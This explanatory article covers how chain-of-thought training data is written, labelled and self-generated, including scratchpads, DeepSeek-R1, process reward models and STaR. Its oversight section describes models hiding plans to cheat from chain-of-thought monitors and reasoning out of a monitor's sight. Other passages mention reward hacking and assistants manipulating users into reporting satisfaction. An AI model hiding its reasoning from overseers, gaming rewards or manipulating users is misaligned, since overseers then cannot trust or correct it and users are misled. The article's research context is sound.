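# Chain-of-thought training data: how reasoning traces are made and what models learn from them

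## What is chain-of-thought training data?

Chain-of-thought training data is step-by-step reasoning used to train language models to work through problems. People write or mark some of it, and models generate the rest. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a language model writes before its final answer. A reasoning trace is one recorded chain of thought for one problem, whether a person or a model wrote it. For 17 × 6, a trace might be "10 × 6 is 60, 7 × 6 is 42, together 102", followed by the answer, 102.

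Developers use this data to build reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). People also read the chain of thought to check what a model is doing.

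### How a language model learns

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces such as words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its next-token probabilities. It usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of general text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model in the same way on a much smaller set of example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of learning from example responses. A verifier (a program, model or person that decides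 whether an answer or a step is correct) scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

### From scratchpads to reasoning models

A transformer, the standard design for these networks, passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token. A model that has to answer at once therefore uses no more computation on a hard sum than on an easy one. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) addressed this by changing the training text rather than the network's design. They wrote out the steps of a calculation before the answer, in a section they called a scratchpad, and fine-tuned models to produce both. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad shows 9 and 7 being added to give 6 with a carried 1, then 2, 5 and the carried 1 being added to give 8. The answer, 86, follows. Spaces between the digits make each digit a separate token.

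Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 sums with numbers of one to eight digits. Beyond a certain size, the models trained with scratchpads, or written-out intermediate steps, could add. Larger models also did better on nine- and ten-digit sums, which were longer than any in their training data. Models trained only on questions and answers failed even at the largest size. In another test, fine-tuning a 137-billion-parameter model to write out each executed line and the state of the variables raised its accuracy at predicting the output of short synthetic programs from 20% to 41.5%. But when the training data came from only 374 real programming tasks, the model that wrote out the steps got 5% right, while the model that answered directly got 10%. Writing out the steps gave better results than answering directly only after training on more traces, some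 of them from programs the model itself had written.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without any training, by placing eight worked problems with written-out reasoning before a new question. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3, and the solution states that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11 before giving the answer. (GPT-3 users had stumbled on much the same trick in July 2020, by having a fictional character talk through sums.) On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Gains appeared only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models produced fluent chains of thought that made no sense, and did worse than when they answered directly.

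Wei and colleagues tested why chain-of-thought prompting worked. When they had the model write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, it scored about the same as with no reasoning, so extra tokens alone don't explain the gain. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, so the position of the steps mattered as well as their content.

Researchers had already trained models on written reasoning before 2022, but good reasoning was expensive to collect, which is one reason Wei and colleagues preferred prompting. Getting models to produce the reasoning lowered the cost. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to improve its own chain of thought. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American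 high-school students, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI published little about the data, but a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published much more about its own reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### One training example, token by token

OpenAI (2025) gives a small complete case in its guide to harmony, the text format of its gpt-oss models, whose parameters anyone can download. The question is "What is 2 + 2?". Set out as an example for supervised fine-tuning, it looks like this:

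| Part | Content | Tokens | Trained on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question, between markers that show who is speaking | | No, context only |
| Opening of the reasoning | Two markers and the label "analysis" | 3 | Yes |
| Reasoning trace | User asks: "What is 2 + 2?" Simple arithmetic. Provide answer. | 18 | Yes |
| Switch to the answer | Four markers and the labels "assistant" and "final" | 6 | Yes |
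| Answer | 2 + 2 = 4. | 8 | Yes |
| Stop | A marker that ends the response | 1 | Yes |

That makes 36 tokens to learn from. The model handles each token as a number. The digit 2 is number 17, the digit 4 is number 19, and the full stop is number 13. The markers are also tokens, reserved for that purpose. The stop marker is one of the training targets, so the model also learns when to finish.

DeepSeek does the same with a different pair of tags, one that opens the thinking and one that closes it. The text between the markers is ordinary text. In *What Is Reasoning*, Ronacher (2026) calls the separation "a learned convention", and models can fail to follow it. Some older models, with their thinking switched off, wrote their reasoning into a command-line tool instead. The software around the model also relies on the markers. Once a gpt-oss model has given its final answer, OpenAI advises developers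 to drop the reasoning before the user's next question, so the model normally continues the conversation from its answers alone.

Real traces are usually far longer than eighteen tokens. The roughly 805,000 fine-tuning examples in *DeepSeek-R1* average 5,355 tokens, and in many of those tokens the model is reconsidering its earlier work. In one published example, the model reaches a formula, then writes, "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps". It rechecks five steps, finds no mistakes, and reaches the right answer.

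### What each token teaches

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard form, which for a single example is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is the response, which is the reasoning followed by the answer. The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to the token at position *t*, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response. Training averages this loss over the examples in the dataset.

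Take three tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01:

| Probability of the token | Loss, −log *p* | Push on the token's score, 1 − *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

The losses add up to about 5.40, and 85% of that comes from the surprising token. A model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The last column shows how strongly training raises the correct token's score, measured by the slope of the loss with respect to that score, which has size 1 − *p*. The effect is about ten times as strong for the token at 0.01 as for the token at 0.9. In the sum above, any competent model already gives the final 4 a probability close to 1, so training on it changes almost nothing. The model learns mostly from the wording of the trace, which is harder to predict.

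A surprising token may be the difficult step that the model most needs to learn, or it may be a typing error. Yu and colleagues point out that probability alone isn't enough to tell which. Some of the methods they survey train only on the tokens with the highest loss, while another does the opposite and trains only on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. A method called SFTKey trains only on the answer, not the reasoning.

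A valid reasoning step and an invalid one have the same training loss if the model assigns them the same probability, so whoever assembles the data has to check that the steps are correct. During training, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens in the given trace, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

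### Imitated, graded or left free

Reasoning text enters training in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a trace. A grader can also score the reasoning itself, or score only the answer and let the model reason however it likes. People often call all three "training on chain of thought", although they influence the text in quite different ways. DeepSeek used all three, so its work is a convenient example for comparing them.

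DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, with no example reasoning traces. For a mathematics problem, an attempt received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the reference and 0 if not. It also received a reward for putting the reasoning inside the right tags. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains of thought grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length.

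DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each question, subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 use the tags properly. The average accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the whole of each right attempt, including its reasoning, more likely, and the whole of each wrong one less likely. Nobody grades the reasoning itself, so training also reinforces a bad argument that happens to reach the right answer.

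DeepSeek then turned to imitation. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek had people and another model rewrite some of them in a conversational style. It fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on a few thousand of the results. After a round of reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned again on the 805,000 examples mentioned above, which contain about 4.3 billion tokens. Around 600,000 of those examples were reasoning problems with traces generated by an earlier version of the model. Training one model on another's outputs in this way is called distillation.

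Reasoning can be graded in detail with step labels, each of which judges a single step of a solution, but DeepSeek graded it more coarsely. To stop its model from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language, so a trace with 180 such words out of 200 would earn 0.9. This made the traces easier to read but the model slightly worse at its tasks. In the last stage, DeepSeek also trained on general requests, and a separate model scored responses for safety based on both the reasoning and the answer. The model that scored helpfulness was given only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible.

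### Why the difference matters for oversight

Wei and colleagues described a chain of thought as "an interpretable window" into a model's behaviour, but acknowledged that nobody could fully characterise the computation behind an answer. OpenAI later hoped to monitor o1's hidden reasoning for signs of, for example, a plan to manipulate the user. It argued that this would work only if the model were free to express its thoughts unaltered, which rules out training the reasoning itself to follow company policy or please users.

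If training penalises a trace whenever it contains a plan to cheat, the model can escape the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing the plan down. A grader given only the trace scores both the same. Grading traces therefore puts the most direct pressure on monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect properties of a model's behaviour, here by reading its chain of thought. DeepSeek's safety reward grades the reasoning, which OpenAI said it would avoid doing.

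Imitation also shapes the tone of a trace, which can sound candid because someone chose candid-sounding training examples. DeepSeek rewrote traces mainly for product reasons, since users like reasoning in the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this style may win unwarranted trust from users, and that the vivid reasoning mainly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering.

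Leaving the reasoning ungraded also has drawbacks. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, and ungraded text can contain material that companies don't want to publish. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) tells developers not to show the raw text to end users, since it might include harmful content or reveal confidential instructions.

All of this assumes that the reasoning appears in the text. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual sequence of written steps. The report, relayed via TechCrunch in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), alarmed safety researchers because a monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes down.

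## How do people write and mark reasoning for models to learn from?

Before models could generate useful traces of their own, people had to supply the reasoning. Annotators, the people hired to write or label training data, have done four different jobs:

| Job | What the annotator produces | What happens in training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A complete worked solution | The model imitates the solution |
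| Correcting | A replacement for a step that went wrong | The model imitates the repaired solution |
| Marking | A label on each step, such as right or wrong | A second model learns to predict the labels, then scores new solutions |
| Choosing | A preference between candidates | A second model learns to predict the preference, then scores new solutions |

Choosing between two solutions gives the least information about reasoning, because it doesn't show where the rejected one went wrong. Developers use preferences mainly for qualities such as helpfulness and tone, which have no reference answer. In mathematics, which the best-known public datasets cover, annotators have mostly written solutions or marked steps.

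### Writing whole solutions

Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written explanation of the answer. In one problem, two trains take 27 and 17 seconds to pass a man on a platform and 23 seconds to pass each other, and the task is to find the ratio of their speeds. In the explanation, the speeds are *x* and *y*, so the trains are 27*x* and 17*y* long. The time they take to pass each other is then (27*x* + 17*y*)/(*x* + *y*) = 23, which simplifies to 4*x* = 6*y*, a ratio of 3 to 2.

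The dataset, AQuA-RAT, began with 34,202 practice questions for exams such as the GMAT and GRE. Websites publish many of these questions with explanations. Crowd workers supplied another 70,318 questions. Each worker saw five of the original questions, picked one and wrote a similar one with a different answer and explanation. The researchers checked some of each worker's output by hand. They also banned copying from the web and caught it by searching for near-identical problems, since several workers often copied the same one.

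Some workers did little more than change the numbers, which the rules allowed as long as the options and the explanation changed to match. This made the dataset larger without making it much more varied. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) criticised AQuA-RAT for its heavy use of templates and poor quality control of the written solutions. Around 30% of MathQA, a later subset of AQuA-RAT meant to fix these faults, still had inconsistencies.

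Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built GSM8K to avoid these issues. It has only 8,500 problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Freelancers from Upwork wrote the first thousand, and Surge AI, a data-labelling company, then took over the collection. Writers could adapt questions generated by GPT-3 or invent their own, but they had to explain their work as fully as possible and not reuse a setting or template. The team also measured how similar the problems were and gave the writers feedback.

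Other workers then re-solved every problem, and the team fixed or discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. In a second round on a smaller sample, answers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems. These checks compared only final answers, so a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning would pass. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that a larger share of problems might contain subtle errors.

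A 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the full written solutions solved 20.6% of the test problems, against 5.2% for one trained to give the answer directly. But Cobbe and colleagues estimated by naive extrapolation that a fine-tuned model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of the problems, more than 50,000 times as many as their largest model had. They got better results than with fine-tuning alone by sampling many solutions from a model and training a second model to pick one.

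### Correcting and marking a model's work

Human solutions show a model what good work looks like, but they don't cover the model's own mistakes. To find those, annotators have to look at the model's output. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) initially asked annotators to find the mistaken step in a model's solution and rewrite it.

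The rewriting went badly. Some corrections put the result of a calculation before the calculation, which is hard for a model that writes from left to right. Others stayed too close to the reference solution when the model was following a different but valid method. Agreement between annotators was also hard to measure.

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, therefore asked annotators to mark only the first major mistake, which they defined as a step that states something incorrect or has to be undone before the solution can succeed. All the steps before it count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect, so annotators label every step with one judgement.

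The following solution comes from a model that learned only from whether its answers were right. Julia's boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet she rows. She rows 20 feet in 16 seconds, and the shore is 64 seconds away. How much water has the boat taken on when she arrives?

| Step | The model's solution, shortened | Label from the first-mistake rule | Label from the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
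| 1 | Julia rows 20 feet in 16 seconds | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | 20/16 = 1.25 feet per second | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | The shore is 64 seconds away | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | 64 × 1.25 = 80 feet | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | The boat takes on 2 litres every 10 feet | Correct | Correct |
| 6 | So every 10 feet it takes on 2/10 = 0.2 litres | Incorrect | Correct |
| 7 | The rate is 0.2 litres per second | Incorrect | Correct |
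| 8 | 80 × 0.2 = 1.6 litres | Incorrect | Correct |
| 9 | The boat has taken on 1.6 litres | Incorrect | Correct |
| 10 | Final answer: 16 | Incorrect | Correct |

The annotator marked step 6, because 0.2 litres is the amount for one foot, not ten. In step 7, the 0.2 litres is then used as an amount per second, and the multiplication in step 8 is wrong. The final answer, 16, is right, although it doesn't follow from the 1.6 litres in the line above.

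OpenAI marked steps on a much larger scale. Its PRM800K dataset, released in 2023, has about 800,000 human labels on model-written solutions to problems from MATH, which is considerably harder than GSM8K. Labellers gave each step +1, 0 or −1, with 0 for a step that isn't wrong but makes no progress. In one example, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first two steps only set out a plan, and the labeller gave both a 0. The third step got −1. It states that 200,000 = 2<sup>5</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup>, but that product is 320,000. The labeller spent more than four and a half minutes on this solution.

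In the first phase of the project, labellers often rated several candidates for the next step and chose one to continue from. If every candidate was wrong, they could write their own. In the second phase, they marked complete solutions and stopped at the first error. OpenAI chose which solutions to send them using its best model so far for scoring solutions, and found that this made the labels considerably more useful. It screened labellers on 30 questions and later mixed in solutions with known labels to check their work.

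### How step labels train a scorer

A model trained on step labels is a step scorer, which researchers usually call a process reward model. It is normally a language model with its output changed, so that it predicts a label for each step instead of the next word. For a solution with *n* steps, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_\phi(\ell_i \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_i)$$

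Here *x* is the problem, the *s* terms are the steps so far, and the term inside the logarithm is the probability that the scorer, with parameters φ, gives to the annotator's label ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> for step *i*. The formula closely resembles the one for supervised fine-tuning, but it has one target per step instead of one per token. The code in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) implements this by masking every token except the one at the end of each step.

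Developers often score a whole solution by multiplying the scores of its steps. If a scorer gives each of ten steps a 95% chance of being right, the solution scores 0.60. If one of those steps drops to 20%, the solution scores 0.13. A developer can sample many solutions and keep the one with the highest score, or use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

An answer scorer, or outcome reward model, works similarly but takes its labels from the final answer, as in the last column of the table about Julia's boat. It needs no human marking, because a program can compare answers. Cobbe and colleagues trained one on 100 sampled solutions to each problem. With it, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Results improved as the scorer chose from more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then got worse. They attributed the decline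 to wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly, which a larger search is more likely to find.

### Rewarding steps or rewarding answers

Uesato and colleagues tested whether step labels are worth the extra work, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. In the version that took the least work, they sampled 96 solutions to each problem, fine-tuned the model on those with the right answer, and repeated the process. Other versions imitated GSM8K's human solutions or used a scorer to select which of the model's solutions to train on. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a scorer selected one.

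They measured the share of problems with a wrong final answer and the trace error, which is the share of right answers that come with at least one wrong step. Human raters checked 200 right answers from each model to measure trace error.

| Training | Selection at test time | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
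| Imitate human solutions | Answer scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitate human solutions | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward right answers | Answer scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward high marks from an answer scorer | Answer scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitate, then reward high marks from an answer scorer | Answer scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitate, then reward high marks from a step scorer | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

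For a developer who cares only about answers, rewarding answers was more efficient. It came within about two percentage points of imitation in accuracy and needed one to four tokens of human input per question instead of hundreds. But the reasoning was worse. With a majority vote, 19.8% of the right answers had a flawed trace, compared with 11.4% after imitation.

More surprisingly, the answer scorer reduced reasoning errors almost as much as the step scorer did. Its judgements agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warned that the finding might not hold outside arithmetic, because in arithmetic a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other fields, a model can get better results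 by behaving badly, for example by manipulating users into reporting that they are satisfied.

The experiment was also a weak test of step labels. Uesato and colleagues had only 9,856 of them, from 1,560 solutions, and their step scorer started from the parameters of the answer scorer. OpenAI used about 80 times as many labels, on harder problems, and found instead that step labels clearly beat answer labels. Its step scorer, choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, picked a correct one for 78% of 500 test problems. The two results are compatible if step labels matter more on harder problems or in larger quantities, but the experiments differed in too many ways to tell which.

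Step rewards also appeal to people who work on AI safety. An assistant rewarded for a user's overall satisfaction may learn to change what the user wants, because some preferences are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its merits, a later change in the user's preferences earns no reward. But the judges have to understand each action. Uesato and colleagues gave the example of computer chip design, where anyone can measure a layout's area and power use, but only an expert can judge the decisions that led to it.

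### What became of step scorers

The first obstacle was the cost of labeling by hand. PRM800K's 800,000 labels cover only about 12,000 problems, as *ScalePRM* (2025) points out. Researchers turned to automatic labels, often by having a model finish the solution several times from a given step. In a common version, the step counts as correct if any of eight attempts reaches the right answer. But this measures whether a model can still reach the right answer from that step, even if the step itself is wrong. A strong model could continue from step 6 of the Julia's boat problem, notice the mistake and still reach 16, so step 6 would be labeled correct.

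In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba trained scorers on step labels from three sources and tested each scorer on two tasks. The first was to find the first error in a solution, or recognise that there was none. The second was to pick the best of eight solutions, which counted as a success if the chosen solution's final answer was right.

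| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1 score, out of 100) | Picking from eight (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

The F1 score is high only if a scorer does well on both flawed and flawless solutions. The scorer trained on human labels was much better at finding errors overall, with less than a third of the data, although the one trained on sampled continuations did better on the easiest problems, those from GSM8K. At picking solutions, the human-label scorer came last by only a point, and a simple majority vote did better than all three scorers, with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attributed the last place to the picking test, which gives full credit for a right answer with flawed working and so doesn't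 penalize a scorer for tolerating bad steps. Human labels would have helped a developer here a lot with finding where the reasoning failed, but not at all with getting the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the examples where the judge and the sampled continuations agreed on the location of the error. That left about 40% of the data, and a scorer trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. *ScalePRM* needs no reference answers, because it has a model check each step several times and combines the verdicts into a label.

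Reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well, has proved harder to fix. DeepSeek tried step scorers early in its work on R1 and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was right. DeepSeek also concluded that training against a learned step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that the scorer needed retraining. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns against using learned step scores as the main reward. A program that compares final answers is much harder for a model to exploit, which helps explain why R1's training relied on one for mathematics.

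Some newer step scorers write out their reasons before judging a step, as *PRO-Step* (2026) describes. Others learn from formal verification tools instead of annotators (*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026). Researchers have also applied step scorers outside mathematics, to medicine and, in *BioPRM* (2026), to biological laboratory protocols.

### The limits of human reasoning data

People tend to write up a solution after they have found it. The AQuA-RAT explanation of the two trains goes straight from the equation to the answer, with no false start and no check. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that human solutions often leave out reflection and verification, and that imitating them may stop a model from finding better ways to reason. R1-Zero learned without any example traces, which shows that a strong pretrained model can do without human solutions. It doesn't show that human solutions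 would have held the model back, and human traces with the false starts left in might have worked well.

Good annotators are also hard to find. Uesato and colleagues screened 91 people by asking them to find the first major mistake in four solutions to primary-school problems, and only 21 got at least three right. They later dropped four of the 21 for disagreeing too often with the others, and lost about a fifth of their training data. Harder subjects need annotators with more expertise, who are scarcer.

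Even the annotators who passed disagreed, especially about solutions with right answers. Two raters gave the same verdict on whether such a solution was entirely sound 87% of the time. That sounds high, but most of these solutions were sound, so raters would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* the agreement expected by chance. Uesato and colleagues report a kappa of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement, which implies that raters would agree by chance about 80% of the time. The disagreement makes their trace-error figures uncertain. The 11.4% trace error for imitation with a majority vote would be 4.8% if both raters had to find an error, and 18.0% if one were enough. In one case a rater marked a solution wrong because of a blank line before the answer, though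 the researchers considered it correct.

### What people still do

By 2025, the leading method for training reasoning models needed far fewer human-written steps. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power matter more than large-scale annotation. People still contribute to the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning begins. For example, DeepSeek had annotators help rewrite R1's first traces.

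Human examples also remain important for tasks that have no reliable verifier, such as writing. A program can't check whether an essay is good, and a model that grades essays is open to reward hacking. For these tasks, DeepSeek had annotators create examples for supervised fine-tuning and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. Some specialised datasets also still contain human-written reasoning. P-FOLIO, for example, has human-annotated proofs for formal logic problems, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

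People and models sometimes produce traces together. *HY-Embodied-0.5* (2026) describes a family of models that the Chinese company Tencent built to help robots interpret what they see and plan what to do. Tencent began the models' reasoning training with about 100,000 traces from what it calls a "human-model collaborative pipeline". A language model then rated the traces for logic, quality and repetition, and a further check compared the final answers with reference answers. Tencent doesn't explain how it divided the work between people and models, so the traces could be mostly human writing or mostly model output with light edits. In a later round, Tencent started with about a million examples generated by its own model, and about 300,000 traces remained after a stronger model judged the quality of the reasoning.

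## How does a model produce reasoning to train itself on?

A model that already solves some problems can write its own training data, provided that something can pick out its successful attempts. The usual method is rejection sampling, which means generating many attempts and keeping only those that pass a check. For problems with known answers, the loop runs like this:

1. Start with a model and a set of problems that have reference answers but no worked solutions.
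2. Have the model write several traces for each problem.
3. Compare the final answer of each trace with the reference answer.
4. Keep the traces that match and throw the others away.
5. Fine-tune on the traces that remain, exactly as if people had written them.
6. Return to step 2 with the new model, and stop when its accuracy levels off.

Repeated attempts help because a model's traces vary. If a model solves a problem one time in five, the chance that the loop finds at least one correct trace in 16 independent tries is 1 − 0.8<sup>16</sup>, or about 97%. For a problem the model solves one time in a hundred, the chance is only 15%. The loop therefore collects plenty of traces for easy problems, where the model has little left to learn, and few for hard ones.

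### STaR and the known answer

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran a version of this loop on GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters. Their main test was CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday life with five options each. They placed ten worked examples before each of the 9,741 training questions so that the model would copy the format. Those ten examples were the only reasoning supplied to the model.

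They took only one trace per question, at a low temperature (the setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely token). In each round they fine-tuned the original GPT-J, because training the same copy repeatedly risked overfitting it to its own output.

The loop is close to reinforcement learning. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the update that raises the expected reward is

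$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[R_i \, \nabla \log p_M(r_i, a_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is a problem, *r<sub>i</sub>* and *a<sub>i</sub>* are the reasoning and answer that the model *M* writes for it, *R<sub>i</sub>* is the reward, and 𝔼 is the average over the model's possible attempts. The last factor is the same update that supervised fine-tuning makes on an example. The factor before it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong trace contributes nothing, as if it had been deleted. DeepSeek's method for R1-Zero instead gives wrong attempts a negative weight.

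Wrong traces contribute nothing, so the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by giving the model a hint. For each question it missed, they marked the right option in the prompt with the word "CORRECT" and asked for the reasoning again. If the model now ended on that option, they removed the hint and trained on the trace as though the model had produced it unaided. They called this rationalization. It makes reasoning that reaches the right answer much easier to find, because the model is given the answer along with the question.

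| Model and training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Training questions used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, prompted to answer directly | 20.9% | Almost none |
| GPT-J, prompted to reason | 36.6% | Almost none |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-J, STaR without hints | 68.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-J, STaR with hints | 72.5% | 86.7% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on answers only | 73.0% | 100% |

With hints, GPT-J almost matched a model 30 times its size. Hints also helped the model learn addition faster. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. Without them, the model had to master numbers of one length before it made progress on the next. But on the word problems of GSM8K, hints raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7% and added just 0.5% of the training problems to the dataset. Knowing the final number probably helps little when the model can't work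 out the steps in between.

A trace written backwards from the answer may also be a justification that the model would never have found by itself, or no justification at all. In one variant, Zelikman and colleagues left some hints in the training examples, and the model learned that the marked option was always right. In one example, the question is where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. The trace starts with the fact that people wait for flights at an airport, but ends with the train station as the answer. It passed because the reference answer was, oddly, also the train station.

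### Working backwards in a newer pipeline

Developers still use known answers in this way. The *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models that answer questions about images and video, made by the company behind Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. To build the first set of reasoning traces, the team gave a model each question with its correct answer and asked for detailed reasoning connecting the two. The team supplied the answer from the start, whereas STaR used it only after the model failed.

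The team removed duplicates and badly formatted traces, then applied three further steps:

- It measured how many tokens the reasoning shared with the final answer and discarded traces with a large overlap, since those mostly restated the answer.
- It had a judge model shorten long-winded reference answers, to discourage overthinking.
- It resampled the traces by length, so that the set covered short and long reasoning evenly.

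About 400,000 traces remained. The overlap filter catches the crudest backwards reasoning, but it would miss the trace about Billy, which mentions the train station only at the end. None of the three steps tests whether the reasoning supports the answer.

Yu and colleagues describe more recent methods that, like STaR, apply the trick only to failures. The model keeps its own correct traces and rewrites the others with the reference answer as a guide. In 2022 the aim was to get traces for hard questions. The newer methods are also meant to keep the training text close to what the model would write anyway, because training on very different text can damage abilities the model already has. Text that a model samples from itself during training is called on-policy data.

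### Lucky traces

If a model can solve 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the rest, it gets 40 right by reasoning and about 15 by luck. The answer check keeps all of these roughly 55 traces, and fine-tuning treats them alike, even though about 27% of them contain reasoning that had nothing to do with the result.

The share depends heavily on how easy it is to guess:

| Form of the answer | Right by luck | Traces kept | Lucky share |
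|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 30 | 70 | 43% |
| Four options | 15 | 55 | 27% |
| Five options | 12 | 52 | 23% |
| A whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.06 | 40.06 | 0.15% |

More sampling doesn't solve this, and can make it worse. If the model tries each of the 100 questions 16 times and the developer keeps every trace with a right answer, 27% of the kept traces are still lucky guesses. If the developer keeps one trace per question to balance the dataset, that share rises to about 60%, because 16 guesses at a four-option question include a right one 99% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues saw a similar problem when they sampled at higher temperatures instead of using hints. The model reached more right answers through wrong reasoning, its written-out additions became nonsense, and the results were consistently worse.

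Some traces that reach the right answer by luck are easy to recognise. In one, a squirrel has run up to its home, and the question is where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model argues only that squirrels are not small dogs and concludes, "Therefore, the answer is tree". In medicine, the flaws are harder to spot and matter more. *Gazal-R1* (2025), on a medical reasoning model, warns that a model can choose the right option through illogical or factually false reasoning. It cites a study in which a model's accuracy on a US medical licensing exam fell from 62.3% to 51.9% when it had to explain its answers.

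Newer models produce flawed traces too. *FAPO* (2025) used a model as a judge and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of various models' correct attempts. During reinforcement learning, the share stayed at around 30% while accuracy rose. If the flaws came only from guessing, the share should have fallen as the model learned to solve more problems. Its steadiness suggests that training reinforced flawed reasoning along with sound reasoning.

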